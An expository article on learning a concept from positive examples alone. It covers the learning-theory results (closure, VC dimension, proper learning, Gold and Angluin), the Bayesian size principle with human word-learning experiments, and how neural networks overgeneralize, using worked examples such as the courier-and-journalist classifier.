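# Learning a concept from positive examples alone: how far its boundary spreads, and how to detect and limit the spread

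## What does it mean to specify a concept by positive examples alone?

Learning from positive examples is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to recognise a category from cases that belong to it, with no cases confirmed to fall outside it. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1980s. The situation arises wherever people record only the cases they were looking for.

The vocabulary comes from classification. A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and outputs yes or no to a question such as whether an email is spam or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The description consists of features, which are the properties the program has access to, such as the words in the email or the brightness of each pixel. A training example is a case the developer supplies for the program to learn from. A positive example is labeled as a member of the category, and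 a negative example is labeled as a non-member.

The target concept is the set of all cases the developer means to pick out. The learning program, or learner, has no access to that set. It searches through candidate rules, called hypotheses, and chooses one that fits the examples. The chosen hypothesis also picks out a set of cases, and the learner's errors are the cases that belong to one set but not the other.

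Positive and negative examples together constrain a concept's boundary from both sides. If a spam filter rejects a newsletter labeled as legitimate, the mistake shows up in training and the filter changes. With positive examples alone, training can only reveal that a hypothesis leaves out something it should include. A hypothesis that includes too much contradicts none of the examples, so even a rule that counts everything as an instance of the concept fits every possible positive example.

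### Why the negatives are missing

Learning from positive examples alone has been studied since the beginning of the mathematical theory of learning. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) gave the learner a routine that returned a random member of the concept at each call, and sometimes a second routine that checked whether a particular case belonged. He proved that the first routine was enough for certain concepts. In his example, one robot has found a rule for recognising elephants. If the rule is a list of short either-or conditions that must all hold, the robot can teach it to other robots just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears, without pointing out anything that is not an elephant. Valiant required only that teacher and pupil agree on nearly all the inputs that occur naturally, and he accepted that the meaning of a concept passed around in this way might vary considerably.

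In a second paper of the same year, *Deductive Learning*, he gave a reason for leaving out negative examples. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes his remark that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". Non-elephants are everything else, from teapots to rhinoceroses, and no sample of them is obviously the right one. A thousand examples of teapots would do little to help a learner exclude rhinoceroses.

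In other fields the negatives are well defined but rarely recorded. Medical files list the diseases that doctors have found in a patient, and seldom the ones the patient does not have. A patient without a recorded diagnosis may still have the disease, as is often the case with diabetes. The International Diabetes Federation's *Over 250 million people worldwide unaware they have diabetes* (2025) reports that 589 million adults have the disease and estimates that 252 million of them do not know it. On those figures, a learner that treated people who do not know they have diabetes as negative examples would mislabel more than two in five of the adults who have it.

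Click data has the same defect. A shop or a video site records what each user chose, but *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) explains that a missing click can mean either that the user was not interested or that the user never came across the item. Users could supply real negatives by reporting what they dislike, but they rarely do. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) counted such reports on a video service and found that 60% of users had reported at most one in 1,000 videos they had seen, and more than 95% at most one in 100. Reporting a video took several steps, and many people probably skipped what they did not like instead. Bioinformatics and ecology have their own versions of the problem, and practitioners there mostly rely on heuristics, according to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee,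 Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025).

### Goals and language models

A yes-or-no classifier is the simplest thing a developer can teach from positive examples alone. A developer can also teach a learned goal, which is a measure of success or a trained disposition that a system acquires from examples and then acts on. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) let users specify a robot's task with examples of the finished result, such as observations of an open door, instead of a hand-written reward formula. They point out that these examples alone cannot determine how likely a given state is to count as success. If a user has completed a task in two different ways, the collected successes do not show which way works more often, because nobody recorded the attempts. Any method that learns from successes must therefore assume something about how the examples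 were produced.

Adding more positive examples may not make a concept's boundary any clearer. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, observes that the large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. As a result, they contain few examples that show the line between acceptable, mediocre and failed behaviour.

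Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also spend most of their training on positive examples. They first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that in this stage the model "sees only positive examples of fluent language". Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of responses it should give. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, note that bad responses enter only in the last stage, when developers train on human preferences between answers. If developers stop after fine-tuning, the model has had no examples of what to avoid.

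The parallel with a classifier is imperfect because a language model's probabilities over possible texts sum to one, so making good responses more likely must make some other text less likely. But nothing in the training ensures that this other text includes the plausible wrong answers. When Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned a model on correct answers to school science questions, text unrelated to the subject became less likely, but the likelihood of plausible wrong answers hardly fell.

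### With and without unlabeled cases

Two learning situations go by similar names, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

In the first setting, the learner has only positive examples. Ben-David and colleagues define it as follows. Cases occur according to some unknown distribution D. The learner receives n independent draws from D restricted to members of the target concept, then outputs a hypothesis. The error is the probability that the hypothesis and the target concept disagree on a fresh case drawn from the whole of D. The learner is therefore also tested on cases outside the concept, where it must avoid accepting too much, but its examples identify only some of the points it must accept and carry no information about the region outside.

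In the second situation, the learner also has unlabeled examples drawn from the general population, each of which may or may not belong to the concept. Researchers call this PU learning, for "positive and unlabeled." The learner can use the unlabeled examples to estimate what the population looks like and how common the positives' pattern is in it, but it still has no confirmed negatives. Many developers are in this situation, whether or not they think of it that way. A hospital with a list of diabetics usually has its other patients' files too, and the method of Eysenbach and colleagues compares the success examples with an ungraded log of ordinary robot movements.

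### A million phone users

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 phone users, including 1,000 couriers who carry messages for a clandestine organisation and 2,000 journalists who travel and make calls just as the couriers do. A government agency knows the identities of 100 couriers and wants a classifier to find the other 900. The numbers are made up, but real agencies have classified people this way. If the agency has only the records of the 100 known couriers, it is learning from positives alone. If it also has travel and call records for the whole country, it is learning from positive and unlabelled (PU) data.

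Four measures describe how well any rule does:

- The class prior, written π, is the share of the whole population that belongs to the target concept. Here it is 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. It is a fact about the population and does not depend on the rule.
- Recall, r, is the share of true members that the learner accepts.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of non-members that the learner accepts.
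- Precision is the share of accepted cases that are true members.

The following rules all accept every one of the 100 known couriers.

| Rule | People accepted | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the 100 known couriers | 100 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Accept exactly the 1,000 couriers | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Accept everyone who travels and phones like a courier | 3,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 33% |
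| Accept every phone user | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

All four rules fit the examples equally well. The agency can detect the first rule by training the learner on 80 of the known couriers, holding back 20, and checking whether it recognises those 20. A list of 80 names will miss all of them. This test does not detect the last two rules, because they accept the held-back couriers along with a great many other people.

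The third rule deserves a closer look, because its recall and false-positive rate both look excellent. It finds every courier and wrongly accepts 2,000 of the 999,000 non-couriers, about 0.2%. Yet two of every three people it picks out are journalists. The arithmetic behind this is short. Choose a phone user at random. The chance that this person is a courier whom the rule accepts is πr, and the chance that this person is a non-courier whom the rule accepts is (1 − π)f. Precision is the first as a share of the two together:

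precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.001, r = 1 and f ≈ 0.002, precision is about 0.001 / 0.003, or one third. If one phone user in ten were a courier, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 98%. A given false-positive rate lowers precision more when the target is rarer. To reach 90% precision at π = 0.001 while finding every courier, a rule could wrongly accept only about 111 people, roughly one non-courier in 9,000.

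Overall accuracy hides the problem. The third rule classifies 99.8% of phone users correctly, but a rule that accepted nobody would score 99.9%, since it would err only on the 1,000 couriers. The error in the formal definition above counts both kinds of mistake across the whole population, so the third rule would meet even a strict-sounding guarantee, such as an error below 0.3%.

Boundary spread is how far the learned concept extends to cases outside the target concept, measured as the share of the population that the learner wrongly includes, (1 − π)f. For the third rule, it is 0.2% of phone users, or 2,000 people. Like the false-positive rate, it can look negligible when the target is rare, so it needs to be read alongside precision.

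The journalists are ambiguous neighbours, meaning cases that resemble the positive examples in the features available to the learner, but whose membership the examples do not settle. The ambiguity depends partly on the features. If the agency has only travel and call records, and the two groups are alike in them, a rule built on those records will accept about the same share of journalists as of couriers, and its precision cannot rise much above one third. Another feature, such as a register of press cards, might separate the groups, but the 100 positive examples would not establish that it matters. If none of the known couriers holds a press card, it could be that no courier ever does, or that a few of the other 900 use one as cover. A learner that ignored the register would fit the examples just as well.

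The agency also cannot discover the problem by examining its own results more closely. Suppose it runs the third rule over the whole country, counts 3,000 acceptances, and has good reason to think that recall is complete. The denominator of the precision formula is the share of the population that the rule accepts, here 0.3%, so precision equals π divided by 0.003. Every acceptance is correct if the country has 3,000 couriers, but two thirds are wrong if it has only 1,000. The agency's records could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, it has to check whether a sample of the accepted people are couriers, or learn from another source how many couriers there are.

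Positive examples alone don't determine a concept's outer boundary, but every trained classifier has one. What determines where that boundary falls, and who can check it?

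## What can be learned from positive examples and nothing else?

A rule that accepts everything fits any set of positive examples, so learning from them is possible only if the developer restricts the rules the learner may choose from. Suppose a botanist wants to know at what temperatures a certain kind of seed germinates, but has records only of the temperatures at which it did. If any set of temperatures could be the right one, germination at 12 and 19 degrees would imply nothing about 15. But if the botanist can assume that the seed germinates at every temperature between some minimum and maximum, and at no others, then it must also germinate at 15.

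### The smallest answer that fits

The version space is the set of all hypotheses that accept every positive example. For records at 12 and 19 degrees, it contains every range that starts at 12 or lower and ends at 19 or higher. The closure is the set of cases that all those hypotheses accept, here the range from 12 to 19.

A learner that outputs the closure makes no false positives, as long as the target concept is one of the hypotheses. The target accepts all the examples, so it is in the version space, and whatever every hypothesis in the version space accepts, the target accepts too. The learner cannot safely accept anything more. If a case lies outside the closure, some hypothesis in the version space rejects it, and that hypothesis may be the target. (A learner could also decline to answer about such cases.)

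The price of this caution is missed members. In the botanist's problem they can only lie in two strips, between each end of the true range and the nearest example. How many examples keep the strips small? Say the botanist will tolerate missing a share ε of the members, and wants the chance of doing worse to be at most δ. Mark off a stretch at the bottom of the true range that holds ε/2 of the members, and another such stretch at the top. If at least one example falls in each, the learner misses at most ε in total. A randomly drawn member lies outside the bottom stretch with probability 1 − ε/2, so all n examples lie outside it with probability (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/2). The top stretch has the same chance of staying empty. The chance that either one stays empty is therefore at most 2e^(−nε/2), and this is no more than δ when

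n ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 20 × ln 40, or about 73.8, so 74 examples suffice. With 74 records, the botanist has a 95% chance of getting a rule with at least 90% recall, and the rule's precision is 100%. The formula doesn't depend on the class prior or the distribution of temperatures.

The same method works with several measurements if membership requires each of them to lie in some range. The closure is the smallest box around the examples. With k measurements the box has 2k sides, and the same argument gives n ≥ (2k/ε) ln(2k/δ), or 176 examples for two measurements and 16,589 for a hundred. Valiant's robots, which learned to recognise elephants from examples of elephants alone, can also use the closure. A robot starts with every short either-or condition it can express and crosses out any that an elephant violates. The remaining conditions describe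 the smallest concept of that form that contains all the elephants seen so far.

All of this depends on the target being among the hypotheses. If the botanist's seeds came from two varieties, one germinating between 5 and 10 degrees and the other between 20 and 25, the learner would return the range from 5 to 25 and wrongly include 15. More records would never correct this. The agency looking for couriers has a worse problem, because journalists' records look the same and no set of travel and call records picks out the couriers alone. If the agency assumes that couriers fill a box defined by hours of travel and number of calls, the journalists fall inside the box too. The target is therefore not among the hypotheses, so the proof does not apply, and the agency cannot rely on the recall of about 82% and no false positives that it would otherwise expect from its 100 examples.

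### Straight lines

A straight-line classifier accepts everything on one side of a line, a region called a half-plane. Half-planes are among the easiest things to learn from positive and negative examples, but in general they can't be learned from positive examples alone. Lee and colleagues use them to illustrate the classical results, which leave "almost no interesting classes" learnable from positive examples alone.

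The closure, meaning the set of cases that every consistent half-plane accepts, is a convex polygon, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the examples. The polygon has no fixed number of corners, and each new example that falls outside it becomes a new corner.

Suppose a million points are spaced evenly around a circle. A line can separate any one of them from the other 999,999. Let the target be the half-plane that contains the 999,999, and suppose that half of all cases in the population fall on the excluded point and the other half are spread evenly over the rest. The learner receives 100 positive examples. To keep its error to 10%, it must reject the excluded point and accept at least 80% of the others, nearly all of which are missing from its examples. But it cannot tell the excluded point from the other missing points. If it accepts 80% of the missing points, then on average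 over the possible targets it will accept the excluded one four times in five, and each time it will be wrong about half the population. The smallest polygon containing the examples avoids that mistake, but it accepts only the 100 points at its corners.

Raising the number of examples to 10,000 would not help the learner if the circle had a hundred million points. No number of examples is enough for straight lines in every population, whereas 74 were enough for ranges of temperature whatever the population looked like.

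This is a worst case, because half of a real population rarely sits on a single point. Lee and colleagues show that straight lines become learnable again if the learner also has unlabeled cases and the population meets mild assumptions. They also prove that without such help, the impossibility remains even when members make up at least a known share of the population, so scarcity of members is not the cause.

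### Which classes are learnable

The general result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of hypotheses is. A class shatters a set of cases if, for every way of dividing them into accepted and rejected, it contains a hypothesis that makes that division. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can shatter.

Ranges on a line have a VC dimension of 2. They can shatter two points but not three, because no range accepts the outer two and rejects the middle one. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, since they can shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points. Convex polygons have an infinite VC dimension. They can shatter any number of points on a circle, because a polygon whose corners are the accepted points leaves out the rest.

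A class can be learned from positive and negative examples exactly when it has finite VC dimension. It can be learned from positive examples alone exactly when the class of all finite intersections of its hypotheses has finite VC dimension. According to Ben-David and colleagues, this second result comes from Gereb-Graus's 1989 thesis and is now a textbook exercise. Ranges meet the second condition because intersecting them only produces more ranges, so the VC dimension stays at 2. Half-planes can be learned from positive and negative examples but not from positive examples alone, because their intersections include all convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension.

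If the intersections have a finite VC dimension d, outputting the closure works and needs on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. If the dimension is infinite, the problem is always the same as with the circle. This follows from an equivalence that Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) prove in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*: the intersections have infinite VC dimension exactly when, for every number m, there are m cases such that, for each one, some hypothesis rejects it and accepts all the others.

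On a finite set of cases, every VC dimension is finite, so every class is learnable by the theorem. The number of examples the learner needs is then what matters. Thirty yes-or-no features, for example, allow about a billion descriptions. The class of rules that each accept all descriptions but one has a VC dimension of 1, but intersecting these rules can produce every possible set of descriptions, so the class of intersections has a VC dimension of about a billion. Theorists therefore ask that the VC dimension of the intersections grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

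Some classes that can't be learned from positive examples alone become learnable if the learner can also ask whether a chosen case belongs, as Valiant's original learner could. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a learner can learn half-planes and their counterparts in any number of dimensions, even though it must avoid false positives altogether. The paper also shows that the learner still fails if there are infinitely many cases and the target accepts either all of them or all but one. It can ask about thousands of cases without finding an exception, and any case it has neither received nor asked about could still be one.

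### When the answer must be one of the hypotheses

The closure of a set of examples is often not a hypothesis. For example, when the hypotheses are half-planes, the closure is a polygon. A developer may be unable to use such an answer, for instance because a regulation prescribes the form of an eligibility rule. A learner is proper if it always returns one of the hypotheses, and improper otherwise. Requiring a learner to be proper affects which classes it can learn from positive examples alone, but not which it can learn from positive and negative examples together.

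Ben-David and colleagues demonstrate this with a class of two hypotheses, which we can restate using a café that discounts either coffee and tea or coffee and cocoa. The learner sees only receipts for discounted orders, and all of them are for coffee. The closure is "coffee only", which makes no false positives, but a proper learner has to name one of the two pairs. If it names coffee and tea when the discount is really on coffee and cocoa, and half of all orders are for full-price tea, it is wrong about half the orders. Naming coffee and cocoa is just as bad if the discount is on coffee and tea and half of all orders are for full-price cocoa. Choosing at random gives the wrong pair half the time. More receipts do not help if they are all for coffee.

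In 1987 Natarajan found that proper learners that must never accept a non-member can succeed only if the closure of every possible sample is itself a hypothesis. He conjectured that the same requirement applies to proper learners that may accept a few non-members, but Ben-David and colleagues disproved this in June 2026.

A café with an endless menu shows why. Its discount covers coffee and exactly one other item, and again all the receipts are for coffee and "coffee only" is not an allowed answer. A learner that always names tea as the other item will fail if half the customers order tea at full price. If the learner instead picks the other item at random from a list of 800, each item has a 1 in 800 chance, so whatever the customers order, the learner wrongly discounts at most 0.125% of orders on average. The chance that it wrongly discounts more than 5% of them is then at most 0.125/5,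 or 2.5%. The random choice helps, even though it carries no information about which item the discount covers, because no single popular item can make the learner fail every time. About ten coin flips are enough to choose among 800 items, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for a given class, the number of random bits a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/(εδ).

The property that makes this possible is called uniform exterior separability. For every tolerance η, there must be a number M such that every sample has a list of M hypotheses that all accept the examples, and no case outside the closure is accepted by more than a share η of them. M may depend on η but not on the sample. In the café with the endless menu, a tolerance of 1/800 requires a list of 800 pairs, each with a different second item. In the café with only two possible discounts, tea or cocoa must appear in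 at least half of any list, so the property fails for every η below one half. A class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it has this property and finite VC dimension.

The learner sometimes doesn't need to flip coins, because the sample is itself random. Suppose the discount is on coffee alone, on tea alone, or on coffee, tea and one further item. If both drinks appear often on the receipts, the learner must name a third item. For example, it can count the coffee receipts and, if there are 503, name item 503 on the menu. The count varies from sample to sample, so the learner is unlikely to name any particular item. This method fails when the discount is on coffee and one other item and every receipt is for coffee. The sample is then always the same, so a learner that flips no coins always names the same item.

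Natarajan's conjecture is correct for a finite menu. If η is less than 1/n, where n is the number of items outside the closure, the hypotheses on the list contain on average fewer than one of those items. At least one hypothesis therefore contains none of them, and that hypothesis is the closure. A café with 10,000 items can still use a random choice to make a serious mistake very unlikely, but it cannot make the chance arbitrarily small, as the formal definition of learning requires.

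### A case that set theory leaves open

The June result left open which classes a proper learner can learn without random choices. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows that, for at least one class, mathematicians can neither prove nor refute that such a learner exists using only ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.

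The class is built from an infinite set A and an infinite sequence of further cases b₁, b₂, b₃, …, called markers. Each hypothesis accepts either a single case or all of A plus exactly one marker. When a sample contains two or more different members of A and no marker, its closure is A, which is not a hypothesis in the class. A proper learner can return either a single case, which may miss nearly all the members, or A with a marker that may be wrong. A randomized learner succeeds by picking the marker at random. A deterministic learner must vary its choice of marker with the sample, and whether it can do so depends on how large A is.

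Infinite sets can differ in size; for example, there are more real numbers than whole numbers. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can attach a different real number to each member of A. Given a sample without a heavily repeated case, the learner goes through a fixed list of fractions until it finds one with a fair number of the examples' attached numbers on each side. It then computes the marker from that fraction and the number of examples below it. As with the coffee receipts, this count varies by chance, so no single marker is likely to come up.

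If A is vastly larger, every such scheme fails. A theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado guarantees that, for any learner and any sample size, A has an infinite part in which either all samples of distinct cases lead to the same marker or all lead to single cases. If the population's members come from that part, the learner either names the same marker every time or misses most of the members. If it always names the same marker, half the population may be at that marker while the target contains a different one. The language model GPT-6-Pro suggested using this theorem.

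The undecidable case arises when A has a particular size between these extremes, written ℵ_ω. The axioms do not settle whether there are more real numbers than that. They are consistent with a mathematical universe in which there are more and a learner exists, and with another in which A counts as vastly larger and no learner exists.

Almost none of this affects practical problems, because anything a computer can store is a finite string of symbols, and such strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The axioms settle the question for all collections of cases that can be numbered, and for many larger ones. The class must have finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability, and the closure of every single example must be a hypothesis. Even then, learning without randomness may require many examples. The number that Ben-David and colleagues can guarantee to be enough grows with the cube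 of 1/(εδ), and that cube is 8 million for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, before any other factors. A developer can avoid the issue by giving the learner a random number generator.

### Identifying a language from its sentences

E. Mark Gold met the same obstacle in 1967, before Valiant's theory. He wanted a precise model of learning to speak a language, partly because it was a puzzle how children do it. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the model. A language is a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence, called a text, in which every string in the language eventually appears and no others do. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

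For some simple families of languages, no learner can succeed on every member. Suppose a family contains one infinite language and all its finite subsets. A learner that always guesses the set of sentences it has received so far will eventually be right about every finite language, but it will keep changing its guess forever on the infinite one. To succeed on the infinite language, a learner must guess it after finitely many sentences. But those sentences also form a finite language in the family, and a text for that language can keep repeating them. The learner has then guessed too large a language, and no later sentence will contradict the guess.

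In 1980, Dana Angluin found the condition a family must meet to avoid this problem. Each language must have a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its sentences. Any smaller language in the family that lies wholly inside it must lack at least one of those sentences. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess the language without the risk that the correct answer is a smaller language inside it. The infinite language above has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a language in the family. Angluin proved that a program can learn a family from text exactly when some procedure can list a tell-tale for each language.

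Gold's test of success is more lenient than the one for classifiers because it sets no deadline and doesn't penalize wrong guesses before the learner settles on the right one. Consider the family of sets that each contain every whole number except one. A learner in Gold's model can always guess that the exception is the smallest number it has not yet received. Once all the numbers below the true exception have appeared, the guess is right and stays right. But a learner that must reach a given accuracy from a fixed number of examples fails on this family, for the same reason as on the circle. The exception may make up half the population, and the learner can't distinguish it from any other number missing from the sample.

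Limiting the number of rules can make even rich families of languages learnable. *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful* considers languages defined by a kind of logic program. With no limit on the number of rules, these programs can define every context-sensitive language, a broad class that includes every finite language. If each program has at most n rules, for any fixed n, a learner can identify the languages from positive examples. A long list of unrelated sentences needs many rules, so the limit excludes many of the finite languages that create Gold's trap.

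## Why do some learners stay close to the examples while others reach far beyond them?

Restricting the hypotheses usually leaves more than one that fits. After germination at 12 and 19 degrees, the botanist's version space still contains the ranges 12 to 19, 10 to 22 and 0 to 40, and the learner must choose among them or blend them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one rule over another that fits the examples equally well. A learner that outputs the closure has an extreme bias towards small concepts, whereas one that always picked the widest range would fit the same records and spread much further. A bias can also favour one kind of rule over another. Most people who read the list "robin, heron, finch" will think of birds before words containing an "n".

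### Why several similar examples favour a small concept

People narrow a concept even when they see no negative examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum (1999) gave people a few numbers between 1 and 100 and asked which other numbers belonged to the same concept. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they thought a number was more likely to be outside the concept than inside it if it was more than about two or three below 16 or above 23, even though many wider ranges also fit the four examples.

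Tenenbaum explained this with Bayesian probability, and *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) developed the explanation further. The learner starts with a prior probability p(h) for each hypothesis h, which is how plausible the learner finds h before seeing any examples. The learner multiplies this by the likelihood p(X | h), the probability of getting the examples X if h is the true concept. Rescaling the products to sum to one gives the posterior probability of each hypothesis.

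The preference for small concepts comes from the likelihood. Suppose the examples are random draws from the concept. If the concept has |h| members, each draw picks any given member with probability 1/|h|, so n independent draws give

p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as every example belongs to h, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle. A smaller concept gives the same examples a higher probability, and its advantage multiplies with every further example.

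Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4 and 16, which could come from the 50 even numbers up to 100 or from the seven powers of two. Before seeing them, it considers "even" ten times as plausible. After seeing only the 2, it gives "even" a posterior probability of 58%, so it thinks 12 probably belongs to the concept. After all three numbers, the probability of "even" is under 3%. All three examples are consistent with "even", but three random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two.

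With more than two hypotheses, the learner judges a new case by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. Its judgments can therefore be graded after one example and almost all-or-nothing after several.

The size principle cannot produce a useful concept without a prior. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that if every possible set of cases were equally plausible at the start, the best hypothesis would always be the set of examples and nothing else, as with the agency's list of 100 names.

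### Ten couriers

If the concept is "couriers", a random draw picks each of the 1,000 couriers with probability 1/1,000. If it is "couriers and journalists", which adds the 2,000 journalists with similar records, that probability is 1/3,000. Each known courier therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller concept by 3, and ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Even if the agency began by thinking the smaller concept a thousand times less plausible than the larger one, it would end up thinking it about 59 times more plausible.

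But the agency gets this benefit only if its features can distinguish couriers from journalists. Travel and call records can't, so the learner has no smaller concept to choose. Adding the register of press cards makes one available, namely people who travel like couriers and hold no press card. If all 2,000 journalists hold cards, ten examples drawn from the larger concept would be extremely unlikely to include no cardholders.

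Ten examples are still weak evidence about rare exceptions. If 20 of the 1,000 couriers carried a press card as cover, a random sample of ten couriers would include none of those 20 about 82% of the time.

The calculation also depends on the sizes of the concepts, which can't be learned from the ten examples. The agency must find out from another source that three times as many people fit the broader rule.

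### When the same examples carry no such evidence

The size principle assumes that the examples were drawn from the concept, an assumption called strong sampling. Under weak sampling, somebody picks cases without regard to the concept and then finds out whether each one belongs.

Suppose an analyst takes ten names from a hotel's guest list and asks an informant whether each person belongs to the target group. The informant says yes to all ten, and none of them holds a press card. The informant would give the same answers whether the target is couriers alone or couriers and journalists. The lack of journalists reflects who was staying at the hotel, and the likelihood of the answers is 1 under both hypotheses, so the odds between them don't change.

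The answer depends on how the examples reached the learner. If the analyst instead drew names at random from the whole country and passed on only those that got a yes, those names would be random draws from the concept, and the 59,049-to-1 ratio would apply again. The standard theory of learning from positive examples assumes this kind of draw. A real list of known couriers may be more like the hotel case, because investigators find people where they happen to look.

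### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people narrow the meaning of a new word in this way. They showed 22 university students photographs of objects with invented names such as "fep", then asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 test pictures. On each trial the students saw either one example, such as a Dalmatian, or three, such as three Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals. Parallel sets used vegetables and vehicles. The test pictures always included two objects of the narrow kind (Dalmatians), two others of the everyday kind (dogs), four others of the broad kind (animals) and 16 unrelated objects.

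Two further experiments each tested 36 children, aged three to five, using toys. In the second, the experimenter named the single example three times so that both groups heard the word equally often. The table gives the share of test objects to which people extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Learners | Examples | Narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Rest of everyday kind (dogs) | Rest of broad kind (animals) |
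|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults | Three of the narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, choosing freely | One | 85% | 31% | 3% |
| Children, choosing freely | Three of the narrow kind | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Children, asked about each toy | One, named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, asked about each toy | Three of the narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

When the adults saw two more Dalmatians, their acceptance of other dogs fell from 76% to 16%, but they still accepted Dalmatians. Varied examples had the opposite effect. After seeing three different dogs, adults accepted 91% of the other dogs, and after three different animals, 87% of the other animals.

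The adults always did the one-example trials first, so practice might explain part of their change. It cannot explain the children's change, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three. All the categories were familiar, though, and people may narrow less readily when they don't already know a smaller category that fits the examples.

Later work makes the effect look less dependable. Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults the three examples side by side. *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (2016) describes a follow-up in which people saw them one after another. The effect reversed, and seeing three Dalmatians no longer discouraged people from calling other dogs feps. A Bayesian learner would draw the same conclusion from both presentations, so memory and attention must play a part.

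People also vary in what they assume about sampling. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked people to judge which other things share a property. They followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but still not consistently. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people's answers in the number game with several Bayesian models, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The standard model scored 0.36, and a version without the size principle, in which a hypothesis either fits or does not, came slightly closer at 0.33.

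Psychologists' models disagree about the effect of seeing more examples. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) contrasts models of generalization, in which more examples narrow a category, with models of categorization, in which more examples make people more likely to put a new item into it.

### A network trained to say yes

A neural network that outputs yes or no has no built-in bias toward small concepts. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a penalty. For a positive example, the usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to "yes". This penalty depends only on the network's outputs for the examples, so a small concept and a large one that fit the examples equally well receive the same penalty.

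A very small network shows what happens. It has three inputs: a constant 1, a 1 for people who travel like couriers, and a 1 for people without a press card. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score z, and then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each training step raises every weight in proportion to (1 − p) times the input. The known couriers have a 1 on all three inputs, so the weights start at zero and rise together. Once each weight has reached 1, the network gives these answers:

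| Person | Score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 3 | 95% |
| Journalist who travels like a courier | 2 | 88% |
| Person who stays at home, no press card | 2 | 88% |
| Journalist who stays at home | 1 | 73% |

The network accepts everyone, and further training pushes all four probabilities towards 100%. Accepting only people above 90% would pick out the couriers here, but only because of how the developer happened to code the press card. If the developer had entered a press card as 1 and its absence as 0, the press-card input would be 0 for every courier, its weight would never change, and travelling journalists would score exactly as high as couriers.

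The scale of the inputs also matters. If the travel input were 10 instead of 1, its weight would grow ten times as fast and would be multiplied by an input ten times as large, so travel would add 100 times as much to the score as a press card does. The network would then give couriers, who have no press card, almost the same score as travelling journalists.

In practice, developers usually give a network examples to reject, such as a random sample of the population. This stops the network from accepting everyone, but it doesn't make the network use every relevant feature. A random sample of a thousand phone users includes about two journalists who resemble couriers. A network that uses only travel and calls classifies nearly all the thousand correctly, so learning about press cards would reduce its penalty very little. It tends to rely on the features that reduce the penalty soonest, and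 it accepts the journalists who share them.

Which features are easy to learn depends on the network and its training data. Tür, Kamath and colleagues note in *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) that earlier image classifiers relied on texture where people rely on shape. Such a classifier would be more likely to extend "cat" to an object with cat-like fur than to a hairless cat. More varied training data can change which features a network learns. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites a theoretical result that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn to find an item by its content when their training data is varied enough. With too little variety, they learn to find it by its position in the sequence, a shortcut that fails on new data.

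Xu and Tenenbaum raised a similar objection to theories that children learn words by association. If every "fep" so far has been a Dalmatian, then every fep has also been a dog. The features of Dalmatians and the features of dogs both accompany the word 100% of the time, so a learner that only tracks such correlations has no reason to choose the narrower meaning.

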